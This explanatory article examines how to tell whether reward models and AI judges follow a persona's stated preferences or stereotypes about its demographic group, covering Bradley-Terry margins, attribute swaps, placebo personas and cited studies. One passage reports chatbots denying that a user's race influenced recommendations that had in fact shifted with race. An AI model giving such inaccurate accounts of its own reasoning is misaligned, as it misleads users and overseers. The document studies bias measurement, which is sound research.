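# Do reward models follow a persona's stated preferences or the stereotype of its group?

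## What does it mean to score a response on behalf of a persona?

A reward model is a program that reads a question and a candidate answer and returns a numerical score meant to estimate how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Human graders can compare only a small sample of the answers an assistant might give, so a reward model is trained on their comparisons and used to score the rest. An AI judge does much the same job without this special training. It is an ordinary language model (a program that produces text) instructed to read two or more answers and pick the best one.

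Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *EVALUESTEER* that the training data for early reward models pooled many annotators into one signal, so the models estimated the taste of an average person. Because people differ, researchers increasingly ask which answer a particular user would prefer. The reward model or judge receives the question along with a persona, a written description of a real or invented person. Scoring answers by how well they suit that description is called persona-conditioned evaluation. A high score may mean that the system responds to the individual, or only that it reproduces what people tend to assume about groups such as 72-year-olds, women or nurses.

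### How comparisons become scores

A reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. These labels are opinions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and from within a culture. It adds that two reasonable people may disagree, and that some annotators reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

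To turn such choices into numbers, most developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item *i* has a hidden strength $p_i$, always positive, and the probability that a judge prefers it to item *j* is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

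Writing each strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, lets the score $r_i$ take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives the two answers equal chances of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives the first answer about a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 gives it about 88%. At a margin of −2, its chance falls to about 12%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the preferred answer, so it is 0.13 for a margin of 2 in the right direction and 2.13 for the same margin in the wrong direction.

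A raw score therefore means nothing by itself, since adding 10 to every score under one prompt leaves the margins between answers unchanged. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) infer in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that scores under different prompts need not share a scale. This applies to personas because a persona is part of the prompt. Suppose an answer scores 3 when the persona gives an age of 72 and 1 when it gives an age of 25. This doesn't show that the answer suits the older user better, since the rival answer's score may have dropped by the same two points. It is safe to compare the margin between two answers under one persona with the margin between the same two answers under another.

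For a related reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the score as an absolute measure of worth. Among other checks, it recommends pairwise accuracy, which uses pairs of answers that were not in the training data and have a known preferred answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, or in which an AI judge picks that answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

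Pairwise accuracy measures how often a system picks the right answer, not how it chose, so a system can score well above chance on a test of personalisation without any information about the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a list of things a particular user wanted and the other deliberately misses them. In the main comparison, the systems saw the question and the two answers but not the user's profile. The best result in any subject area was 75.94%, by Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Ma and colleagues say accuracy exceeded 50% because many of the things that individuals want, such as a clear structure or advice they can act on, are things that nearly everyone wants.

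### How a persona enters the input, and what is in it

To score a response on behalf of a persona, the tester puts a text description of the persona in front of the question. The reward model then scores the answer given both the description and the question, and the formula above still applies. An AI judge receives the description in its instructions. In the prompt that Ghate and colleagues used, the judge gets the user's profile, the question and two responses, and must choose the response "this specific user would prefer" by answering with a single letter, A or B. This gives a choice but no margin. The choice can also depend on which answer comes first, so Ma and colleagues shuffled the order. The literature uses names loosely here, with Ghate and colleagues calling both kinds of system reward models and Ma and colleagues calling the judges "generative" reward models.

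The content of the description matters much more. Some personas contain only group membership. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested open reward models on prompts that included a demographic attribute, a fact such as age, gender, race, religion or occupation that places the user in a group. The prompts included it in one of three ways: a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as if one were female, or a survey question about sex with the answer filled in. None of these includes what the user would like from an answer, so any change in the scores can come only from the attribute and its wording.

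Stated preferences, at the other end, are the parts of a persona that describe what the user wants from a response. Ghate and colleagues put four of them into each full profile, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. One invented user prefers "detailed, comprehensive explanations with thorough elaboration". A reward model can act on that sentence without assuming anything about what such people are like.

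Much of what real profiles contain falls between the two. The same profiles hold about 200 statements drawn from respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Examples include that God is not important in the respondent's life, that the respondent has confidence in the press, and that their family has often or sometimes gone without enough food. These statements are about the respondent personally rather than a demographic group, but they don't specify how to answer a question, so someone has to infer that. Ma and colleagues built profiles that also require inference, using up to ten earlier questions by the same user. When they added this history to the input of reward models trained on plain questions and answers, accuracy fell. When a separate model first turned the history into an explicit list of what the user would probably want, accuracy recovered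 and in many cases exceeded its original level.

Stereotyping can arise when a system infers something about a person from their group rather than from their own words or history. Elle uses an earlier definition of a stereotype as a trait broadly associated with a demographic group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. One example is the belief that old people cannot cope with computers, which casts them as less capable. A broader sense, which also covers milder assumptions and those true of most members of a group, is enough for measuring what a score responds to. Whether a system may ever act on such assumptions is a separate question. Stereotype matching means scoring a response higher because it fits common assumptions about the persona's demographic group. Preference conditioning means scoring it higher because it fits what the persona has said or shown it wants.

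### Two users aged 72

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to back up the photos on a laptop and gets two responses that would both work. Response A gently explains the steps in plain language: plug in the external drive, wait until its icon appears, open the Pictures folder, drag it across, and don't worry if the copying takes a while. Response B gives two terse commands to paste into a terminal, with no explanation.

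One persona reads: "I am 72. Please give me plain steps." A reward model scores response A two points above response B. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to an 88% probability that this user prefers A. The known label is also A, so the tester marks the pair as correct.

Response A may have won because the persona asked for plain steps, or because the persona is 72 and old age and patient explanation tend to go together in the text and preference labels that shaped the model. Both explanations predict the same winner and could produce the same margin, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them. On a test set of a thousand elderly personas who all ask for plain steps, a scorer that uses only the request and a scorer that uses only the age would both reach 100% accuracy.

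If the age stays the same but the request changes, the persona might say, "I am 72. Just give me the commands." This persona is counter-stereotypical, meaning that its stated preference goes against the common assumption about its group. A scorer that follows the request reverses its margin to −2, gives A a 12% chance and gets the pair right. A scorer that follows the age still puts A ahead by two points and gets the pair wrong. This single pair therefore distinguishes the two explanations, which no number of 72-year-olds whose requests match the stereotype could do.

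A real scorer may well use both the stated preference and the stereotype, which makes their effects harder to separate. For example, the persona's age might add half a point to response A, while its request adds a point and a half to whichever response fits it. If the persona wants plain steps, both favor A, which leads by 2. If it wants commands, the request favors B, which leads by only 1 because the age still favors A. The tester marks both pairs correct, although the age contributed to both scores. Success on the counter-stereotypical persona thus shows that the stated preference outweighed the stereotype in this instance, but not that the stereotype had no weight. The tester could detect its influence only by comparing the margins.

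Failure is ambiguous too. Ghate and colleagues tested six reward models and judges without any information about the user, and most of them favoured longer answers. A scorer with that bias would pick response A for both personas, and for a 25-year-old as well. To show that the age caused the failure, a tester has to remove or change it and see whether the margin changes, as in the controlled comparisons in the next section.

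### What training does with the score

Which explanation holds matters more because developers use scores to shape what assistants write, not only to rank answers on a leaderboard. The simpler method is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant drafts several answers (16 in the experiments of Ma and colleagues) and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning has a more lasting effect because it changes the assistant itself, making high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods push the assistant's answers toward whatever raises the score. An assistant trained on a scorer that follows the age in the example above will learn to give gentle steps to 72-year-olds, including those who have just asked for commands.

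A good test result gives only weak protection against such surprises. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and again by how well the answers produced using each model met users' wishes. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and the least accurate reward model came second under both methods. Six models provide only thin evidence, but the agreement was still better than they found for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

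Demir and colleagues describe almost the same hazard as the photo example. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and standardises the scores within the group. This removes any bonus the reward model gives to every answer under that prompt, but not its preferences among the answers. If the reward model scores warm answers higher for one group of people and bare lists higher for another, the assistant will learn to treat the two groups differently. To test for this, they tuned a small language model on conversations that did not refer to people, then trained it against an openly available reward model. The prompts for this second stage came in pairs that differed only in race or gender, with requests for which the difference should not matter. Before this stage, answers written for one group scored almost the same under a given prompt as answers written for the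 other with the group words swapped. Afterwards the scores differed, because the assistant had learned to write answers that the reward model favoured only under the prompt naming that group. The paired prompts stated no difference in preferences that could have justified this.

The stereotype can enter earlier, through the annotators' labels. "Preference labels indicate which response is preferred but not why," write Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) in *From Constitutions to Control*. They tested the consequences by deliberately corrupting the labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose gender showed only in a name and pronouns. When a label went against the gender stereotype, they flipped it with some probability, which they raised from one run to the next. They fitted conventional reward models to the labels,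 used each one to select the best answers from a fixed pool, and trained assistants on those answers. The more labels they had flipped, the more often the assistants recommended the stereotypical job. The assistants' film recommendations also became more stereotypical, though the training had contained no films.

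## How can stereotype matching be told apart from preference conditioning?

Suppose a persona has two parts: a demographic part *d*, such as an age, and a stated preference *s*, such as a request for plain steps. Fix one question and two answers to it, A and B, and define the margin under that persona as

$$m(d,s) = r(A \mid d,s) - r(B \mid d,s),$$

where $r(A \mid d,s)$ is the score that A gets when the persona stands in front of the question. Under preference conditioning the margin changes with *s*. Under stereotype matching it changes with *d*, in the direction that common assumptions about the group predict. A tester can separate the two by changing *d* and *s* independently, provided that margins under different personas mean the same thing.

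### Why margins can be compared when scores cannot

A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt is fitted only to the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to every score under that prompt doesn't change the fit. The constant can be different for each prompt, and the persona is part of the prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, describes the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason. One reward model might add 5 points to every answer for a 72-year-old user and another might subtract 5, and both would fit any amount of such data equally well. The difference wouldn't matter to the user either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that two reward functions differing only by such a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal assistant under the usual training objective.

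The constant is free only because developers collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that theory does not require this, and comparisons across prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Helping or Herding?* uses a simpler method, a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero. This sets the constant by convention. If the sum were exactly zero, A's score would be half the margin and would add no information beyond it.

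Demir and colleagues found that their reward model scored the same answer higher under prompts that named white or male people. The free constant could produce that gap by itself, but it adds the same amount to every answer, so it cannot explain why the gap was larger for answers that the assistant had written under those prompts.

An AI judge that replies with a letter gives no score, but a tester who can read the model's probabilities can still compute a margin. If the judge answers A with probability *p*, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ are the Bradley–Terry margin that would give A that probability. Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* applied this measure to four openly available language models that chose between flights, hotels and phones. In one flight question, option A cost $200 and took five hours, while option B cost $350 and took two. One model always gave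 A less than one chance in a thousand, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19 depending on how many blank lines followed the question. A test that recorded only letters would have missed this variation, because the model's choice never changed.

### Two ages and two requests

This table shows invented margins for a reward model comparing two answers to the laptop question under four personas. Answer A is the gentle explanation, and answer B is the two terse commands.

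| | Asks for plain steps | Asks for terse commands |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 72 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Aged 24 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Changing the request moves the margin by 1.2 at either age, and changing the age moves it by 1.8 under either request. The four margins average 0.1, a slight lean toward A that is independent of the user's age and request. The request does affect this scorer's margin, but the user's age affects it one and a half times as much.

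A positive margin is correct for users who want plain steps, and a negative margin is correct for users who want commands. Accuracy is therefore 100% on the two stereotypical personas (the 72-year-old who wants plain steps and the 24-year-old who wants commands) and 0% on the two counter-stereotypical ones. On an even mix of the two kinds, accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, although this scorer responds to the request every time.

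Accuracy can also rise sharply while reliance on age stays the same. Suppose further training raises the effect of the request from 1.2 to 2.2 and changes nothing else. The margins become 2.1 and −0.1 for the 72-year-old, and 0.3 and −1.9 for the 24-year-old. All four now have the correct sign, so accuracy on the counter-stereotypical personas rises from 0% to 100%, but age still changes the margin by 1.8.

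The ratio between the two effects is only a rough guide, because it depends on the wording of the request and the ages compared. "I'd rather have plain steps" is a weaker request than "plain steps only, please", and 72 is further from 24 than from 60. Whether age still changes the margin after the user has stated a preference depends less on the wording. The answers must also suit the test. Both solve the laptop problem for a user of any age, but if B relied on tiny on-screen text, a difference between ages might be justified.

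In practice, the effects of age and stated preference don't always simply add. If the 72-year-old who wants commands had a margin of −1.0 instead of 0.4, age would change the margin by 1.8 when the user asked for plain steps but by only 0.4 when they asked for commands. The average, 1.1, would describe neither case. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a tester can see it only by reporting all four cells.

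### Removing an attribute, or replacing it

Attribute ablation deletes part of the persona, such as "I am 72", and measures how much the margin changes. A large change shows that the judgment depended on the deleted text. A small change is weaker evidence that the attribute did not matter, because the rest of the persona may convey much the same information. For example, a persona that mentions twenty years of retirement still suggests old age after "I am 72" is deleted.

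In Mohammadi's flight question, the effect of a price depended on the surrounding text. Removing the $350 price from the full question shifted one model's log-odds by 1.50 toward option B, which makes sense because B was the more expensive flight. But when placeholders replaced everything else in the prompt, including the price shifted the answer by 0.25 toward B, the opposite of its effect in the full question. Removing an attribute from a full persona and adding it to an empty one can therefore show effects in opposite directions. Mohammadi also cautions that text with many masked words is unfamiliar to the model, so its response to such text is an extrapolation.

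Deletion does not leave the model with a neutral user, either. If a scorer treats a user of unknown age as if they were 24, its score will not change when the tester deletes "24" but will change by 1.8 when the tester deletes "72", even though it used the age in both cases. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) looked for such defaults in two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, by asking them to rate how offensive or polite a text was. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models' ratings were closer to those of white human annotators than to those of Black annotators, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. These effects are small, and the study as a whole found no clear default person, but they are reason enough not to treat a prompt without a persona as free of demographic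 assumptions.

It also matters when the deletion happens. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with added components to sort news articles into categories using a user's earlier articles. Hiding that history only at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but the model with history was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without any. The larger figure includes the disruption caused by removing an input the model was trained to use. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of reward models with the same architecture and settings, one with a numerical encoding of the persona text and one without it.

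An attribute swap changes one detail of the persona, such as the age from "72" to "24", and leaves everything else in place. It is a cleaner test than a deletion because length and grammar barely change. A change in the margin shows that the scorer responds to the attribute, but not whether it should. If the persona states no preference, age may be the only clue to what the persona would prefer, and the swap cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from a stereotype.

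The wording of an attribute also complicates swaps. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of persona prompt, which may introduce a user as "a Hispanic woman", as "a person of gender female" or only as "Ms. Garcia". A surname may suggest ethnicity and perhaps nationality or class, so swapping names changes more than one attribute. A swap can also contradict the rest of the persona, for example by changing a user's age to 24 when the persona says they have been retired for ten years. Even a sensible swap may alter what the model assumes about things the persona leaves out. Mohammadi cites earlier work that found this problem with prices, and a change of age could affect the model's guess about the user's income, eyesight or laptop. Some of those guesses are the stereotype that the tester wants to detect, so a test that held them all fixed would miss it. The tester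 can instead specify the facts that would justify a different answer, such as whether the user has worked as a programmer.

A result from a single wording is weak evidence. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the cheaper fare in 1,024 equivalent versions of the flight question. For one model, this made the cheaper flight less likely in 429 versions, more likely in 347, and had no effect in 248. A researcher who tested one version could have reported an effect in either direction. The effect of swapping ages could also depend on the wording, so a tester should repeat the swap across several wordings and many questions and record the direction of each change.

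### Personas that go against the assumption

A scorer that fails on counter-stereotypical personas may favour long answers in general as well as follow a stereotype. If the invented scorer had such a length bias, and its average margin were 2 instead of 0.1, the 72-year-old who wants commands would have a margin of 2.3 in favour of the gentle explanation. The 24-year-old who wants commands would have a margin of 0.5, also in favour of the explanation, even though the stereotype predicts the right answer for that persona. Age would still move the margin by 1.8, but a tester who had only the counter-stereotypical personas could not separate the length bias from the stereotype.

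The tester also has to decide what the stereotype is. This is easy for old people and computers, but harder for the tone in which nurses like to read tax advice. If the tester guesses wrong, the persona labelled counter-stereotypical doesn't contradict a stereotype. A model's training data may also include few descriptions of unusual combinations, such as 90-year-olds who want shell commands, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliarity rather than stereotyping. A persona that is just as unusual but involves no group stereotype would help to check this.

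### Giving the scorer someone else's profile

Real users often have a history of earlier questions or answers, which has no obvious opposite. Testers therefore use a scrambled profile: they give the system another user's information and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly falls, the system was making little use of what was particular to the user, but a large fall is harder to interpret.

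In the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues, accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random user's. This 10.1-point gap could partly reflect subject matter rather than personalisation, because a random user also reads about different subjects. When the researchers replaced the full articles with category labels alone, the gap was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. When they assembled artificial histories from other people's articles, matched to the user's in category and text similarity, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. One of the two uncertainty intervals they computed for this remaining gap includes zero.

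Much of the original gap arose because the wrong profile lowered the score. A model trained without any history scored 77.1%, almost 8 points better than the model given a random user's history. Without this comparison, that difference would have looked like a benefit of the true profile in a scrambled-profile test. The study tested article classification, not reward models, but the same confusion could arise wherever profiles reflect subject matter as well as a person's tastes. *Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of profile selection for personalised text generation, uses a similar series of replacements, from records matched on content to whole profiles. It cautions that even these do not identify a causal effect of who the user is.

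Replacing a user's whole profile does not isolate the effect of stereotypes, because the user's demographics, interests and stated wishes all change at once. A more useful test scrambles only the demographics. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) did this in *Necessary for What?* with language models that answered survey questions on behalf of real respondents. Each model saw eight of a respondent's earlier answers and a record of 15 demographic fields. In the scrambled condition, the answers were still the respondent's own, but the record came from a randomly chosen respondent.

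Wang and colleagues then grouped the models' output in two ways, by the respondent's real group and by the group shown in the prompt. The differences between groups mostly followed the label in the prompt, which the researchers call label-following. If the models had relied mainly on the earlier answers, the differences would have followed the respondents' real groups. Synthetic respondents are usually validated by checking whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This check cannot detect label-following because the real group and the label are the same in a correct profile, so a model that relies only on the label can pass. A tester could apply the same regrouping to a reward model by shuffling ages among personas while keeping their requests, then averaging the margins once by displayed age and once by original age.

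### Scoring without any persona

How much a persona contributes depends on what the system would have chosen without it. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for personalised responses, includes a condition with no personal information, where guessing would score 50%. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues showed that a system's actual score without a persona can be much higher.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built datasets in which accuracy without the context should be close to 50%. Each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the preferred answer reverses when the context changes. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one context the better essay uses verified nutritional and historical facts, and under the other it considers the effect on the food industry. A system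 that ignores the context and picks the same answer both times will be wrong once. Nine reward models and judges scored between 49% and 52% without the context, but the same nine scored between 80% and 95% without it on an older dataset, Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new data, and people who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

These preference-reversal datasets test whether a scorer can use a stated context. They do not include cases where the context conflicts with a demographic stereotype, so a scorer could do well on them and still follow the persona's age rather than the request in the laptop example. Testing for that would require adding a demographic attribute whose stereotype favors the wrong answer.

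An average baseline can also hide large differences between users. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label their test pairs on behalf of five invented users, then tested their own reward model without showing it any profile. Its average accuracy was 53%, close to chance, but its accuracy for individual users ranged from 31% to 78% because some users happened to match the model's default preferences and others had nearly opposite ones. A score of 80% with the profile shown would therefore be much stronger evidence that the profile affected the model's choices for the user at 31% than for the user at 78%.

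### Personas with nothing in them

A persona can change a model's answer just by adding text, regardless of the text's content. In the flight question, Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper option with a probability of 0.915. When Mohammadi put "You are a consumer" before the question, with no tastes or demographics, the probability fell to 0.562, a drop of about 2.1 on the margin scale. Adding five blank lines after the question, with no persona, lowered the margin by about 2.0.

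The apparent effect of a real persona depends on the baseline. Describing a budget-conscious consumer raised the same probability to almost 1, a gain of 0.085 over no persona but 0.438 over the empty persona. The example comes from a model that simulates a shopper, and Mohammadi chose the question to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from it how often reward models behave this way. Still, it shows that a tester who compares a persona with no persona may be measuring the effect of an extra sentence.

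A placebo persona addresses this by including details that should make no difference. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes from earlier work the requirement that attributes irrelevant to a task should not affect how well the model performs it. Schäfer and colleagues wrote placebo personas with a height, a star sign, a house number, something the person enjoys and a favourite colour. They compared ratings under these personas with ratings under prompts without specific personal details, and did the same for personas with a gender, race, age, occupation and education.

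The placebo personas moved the ratings about as much as the demographic personas did, and sometimes more. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings moved by an average of about 0.24 points under the placebo personas and 0.19 under the demographic ones. Claude's moved by about 0.21 and 0.16, respectively. On politeness, the two kinds of persona had nearly equal effects. Someone who tested only the demographic personas might have attributed their entire effect to sensitivity to demographics.

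Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographics have a more systematic influence, because the size of the shift sometimes varied with the attribute. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points for personas aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, while the shift stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 across star signs and house numbers. This is suggestive, but they ran each experiment once and did no follow-up significance tests. They also averaged the sizes of the shifts and ignored their direction, so random movements up and down add to the measured effect instead of cancelling. Averaging signed margins avoids this. In the laptop example, a tester could swap house number 12 for 45 across many questions and measure the average change in the margin. If that change is nearly 1.8, the effect of age is little evidence that the model responds to age in particular.

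### Wrong about the user, or wrong about the answer

Even a clean effect of age leaves open where the error arises. A scorer may misjudge what the user wants, or it may know what the user wants and misjudge which answer provides it. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two. Let *c* be the user's true context, here what the user really wants, and $\hat c$ the context that the scorer assumes. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true margin between the answers in context *c*, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the scorer's estimate of it. Then

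$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The left side is the total error in the margin. On the right, $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$ is the scoring error that would remain with the right context, and $|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is the extra error from using the wrong one. The bound follows from adding and subtracting $\hat\Delta_c$ and applying the triangle inequality. As an invented example, suppose a 72-year-old wants commands and the true margin is −2. Given that preference, the scorer would produce −1.5, but it infers from the user's age a preference for plain steps and produces +1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 is scoring error and 2.5 comes from the wrong inference.

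Stereotype matching can be read as this error of inference. It need not involve a false belief about the group. Pitis and colleagues give a more general bound for a scorer that assigns probabilities to several contexts, under which an exaggerated belief also counts as an error. Suppose 60% of 72-year-olds want plain steps and the scorer behaves as if 95% do. If its margins are correct at +2 for those who want plain steps and −2 for those who want commands, the right average margin for a 72-year-old who has stated no preference is 0.4. The scorer gives 1.8, and the entire difference comes from overstating a real tendency.

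An ordinary reward model has no separate step for inferring the context; Pitis and colleagues assume one for their analysis. The split between inferring the context and scoring the responses is also less clear when the persona states the preference outright. If the prompt includes "just give me the commands" and the model still scores the gentle explanation higher, the error might come from an assumption that 72-year-olds don't mean such requests, or from a failure to use the request. Removing the age and keeping the request helps separate the two, because an error that persists without the age comes from the scoring.

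Pitis and colleagues came close to measuring the two parts of the error in a test with five invented users. Their reward model agreed with the users' labels 80.3% of the time when it had the true profile. Agreement fell to 76.2% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 of the user's earlier choices, and to 63.7% when it had only two. Poor inference therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points with 32 choices and 17 points with two. Better inference would not have removed the other 20 points of disagreement, which remained even with the true profile.

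## When is it right to infer a preference from a demographic attribute?

Suppose the 72-year-old with the laptop mentions their age when asking the question but does not say what kind of answer would help. Researchers disagree about whether a scorer may then favour the gentle explanation because of the user's age, and some tests reward behaviour that others penalise. The experiments in this dispute tested models that write or choose answers, not reward models or judges. But anyone who labels the correct answer for a persona like this one also has to decide whether to infer a preference from age.

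### University advice for Black students

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, generated about 120,000 artificial requests and sent them to seven chatbots, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The requests asked which universities to consider, or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some gave no hint of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or used the grammar of a dialect associated with one. The researchers also varied budgets and test scores to reduce the influence of assumptions about wealth and ability.

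They then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government data. For a set of recommendations *R* and a racial group *g*, their main measure is the average share of that group:

$$\text{mean share}(R,g) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\text{members of } g \text{ in } r}{\text{people in } r}$$

Revealing the user's race significantly changed the recommendations (p < 0.001). Stating it explicitly had the largest effect, raising the share of the user's own group in the recommendations. Details associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant. Recommendations for White users hardly changed, however. When the prompt gave no hint of race, each chatbot already recommended universities that were on average between 76% and 84% White. Leaving race out therefore removed the racial stereotypes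 but left a default that suited White users best.

When asked afterwards whether race had influenced their recommendations, the chatbots often said no even though the recommendations had shifted. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested to Black users were on average 12.5% Black when the request gave no hint of race, 17.1% when the chatbot later denied using race, and 36.5% when it acknowledged using it. The size of the shift when chatbots denied using race varied, and it was almost zero for GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users (11.18% against 11.17%).

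The measure cannot separate stereotyping from good personalisation. Recommending a historically Black college to a Black student raises the share whether or not the student wants to attend one, and the users were invented, so nobody could ask them. The chatbots' descriptions are stronger evidence of stereotyping. When users differed only in dialect and all raised the same concern about cost, the chatbots emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users.

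Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has two imperfect options when it is unclear whether users want their identity taken into account. Ignoring identity can deny some users the well-suited answers that others get by default. Using it to recommend homes recalls redlining, the practice of denying minority groups housing and services outside certain areas. The researchers reject personalisation as an excuse for bias, and want chatbots to disclose when they have inferred a user's identity and let the user control how it influences responses. Disclosure would be harder to apply to a reward model, because its scores go to a training program, not a user.

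### Adapting on request, or when the correct answer changes

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) consider demographic personalisation desirable "only when explicitly requested". They study speech models, which can pick up a user's age or gender from the voice alone. By contrast, one other benchmark for such models rewards responses tailored to the speaker's gender without any request, and another rewards copying the speaker's accent.

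Their rule left few kinds of personalisation to test. They included no separate personalisation task for elderly speakers because deciding how to adapt to them would have required assumptions about their needs or abilities. For gender, they used health questions whose answers depend on biological sex and products that differed only in a label such as "men's" or "women's".

One study tested eight speech models on tasks that requested personalisation and on a second set, in which the model chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Adding a text label with the speaker's age or gender improved the requested personalisation. It also raised the rate of stereotypical choices by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 4.7 for women, although the instructions did not ask the models to use the label.

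It is not always clear whether a user who mentions an attribute is asking the chatbot to use it. A user who writes "Keep in mind, I am Black" is asking for that, but one who writes "I am 72" before a question about a laptop might be asking for patience or just making small talk. A persona supplied by a company may also include attributes the user never mentioned in the conversation.

Demir and colleagues instead sort pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender into three classes, based on what the answers should contain. In an invariant pair, such as requests for cooking instructions from a Black and a white user, both users should get the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability. In a dependent pair, the attribute changes what a correct answer contains. For example, a list of notable female filmmakers must name different people from a list of male ones. A pair is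 also dependent if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, makes one version factually impossible, or affects which resources are available. In an agnostic pair, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers could reasonably be the same or different.

Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,737 are invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. These proportions partly reflect the labelling policy, which a language model applied. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default. To label a pair dependent, the model must cite the specific content that would differ. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels encode contestable moral judgments. These judgments also affect their audit of a reward model, which covers only invariant pairs and counts any systematic difference in scores as a bias.

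Under this policy, the answer to the laptop question should probably not change with the user's age, although the dataset does not cover age. But the policy allows some inferences from group averages, because it lets an attribute change a health assessment. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which may not be an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms for many women. An assistant that takes this difference into account is acting on a statistical tendency, as it would be if it gave older users plain steps.

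### The group as a starting guess

A third position is that such tendencies can be used more generally as a weak starting guess when nothing else is known, but should be dropped as soon as better evidence arrives. In support of this, Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailoring responses to users' demographic attributes made the responses more helpful.

Bayes' rule shows how weak the guess should be. With invented numbers, suppose that 70% of 72-year-olds want plain steps and 30% want terse commands. Suppose also that a request for commands is 20 times likelier from someone who wants them than from someone who wants plain steps. After a 72-year-old makes that request, the odds that they want commands are

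$$\frac{P(\text{commands}\mid\text{request})}{P(\text{plain}\mid\text{request})} = \frac{P(\text{request}\mid\text{commands})}{P(\text{request}\mid\text{plain})} \times \frac{P(\text{commands})}{P(\text{plain})} = 20 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 8.6$$

or a probability of about 90%. For the group guess to win despite the request, more than 95% of 72-year-olds would have to want plain steps, or the request would have to be less than 2.4 times likelier from someone who wants commands. A statement of what the user wants should therefore outweigh any ordinary fact about the user's age group.

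The calculation also shows how much age may still affect the margin after a user makes a request. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the correct margin is +2 for users who want plain steps and −2 for those who want commands. Before any request, the average margin should be 0.8 for a 72-year-old and 0 for a user who is equally likely to want either. After a request for commands, the margins should be about −1.58 and −1.81, so the effect of age shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.23. A scorer that adds the same amount for age whatever the user has asked for isn't using age as a starting guess in this sense.

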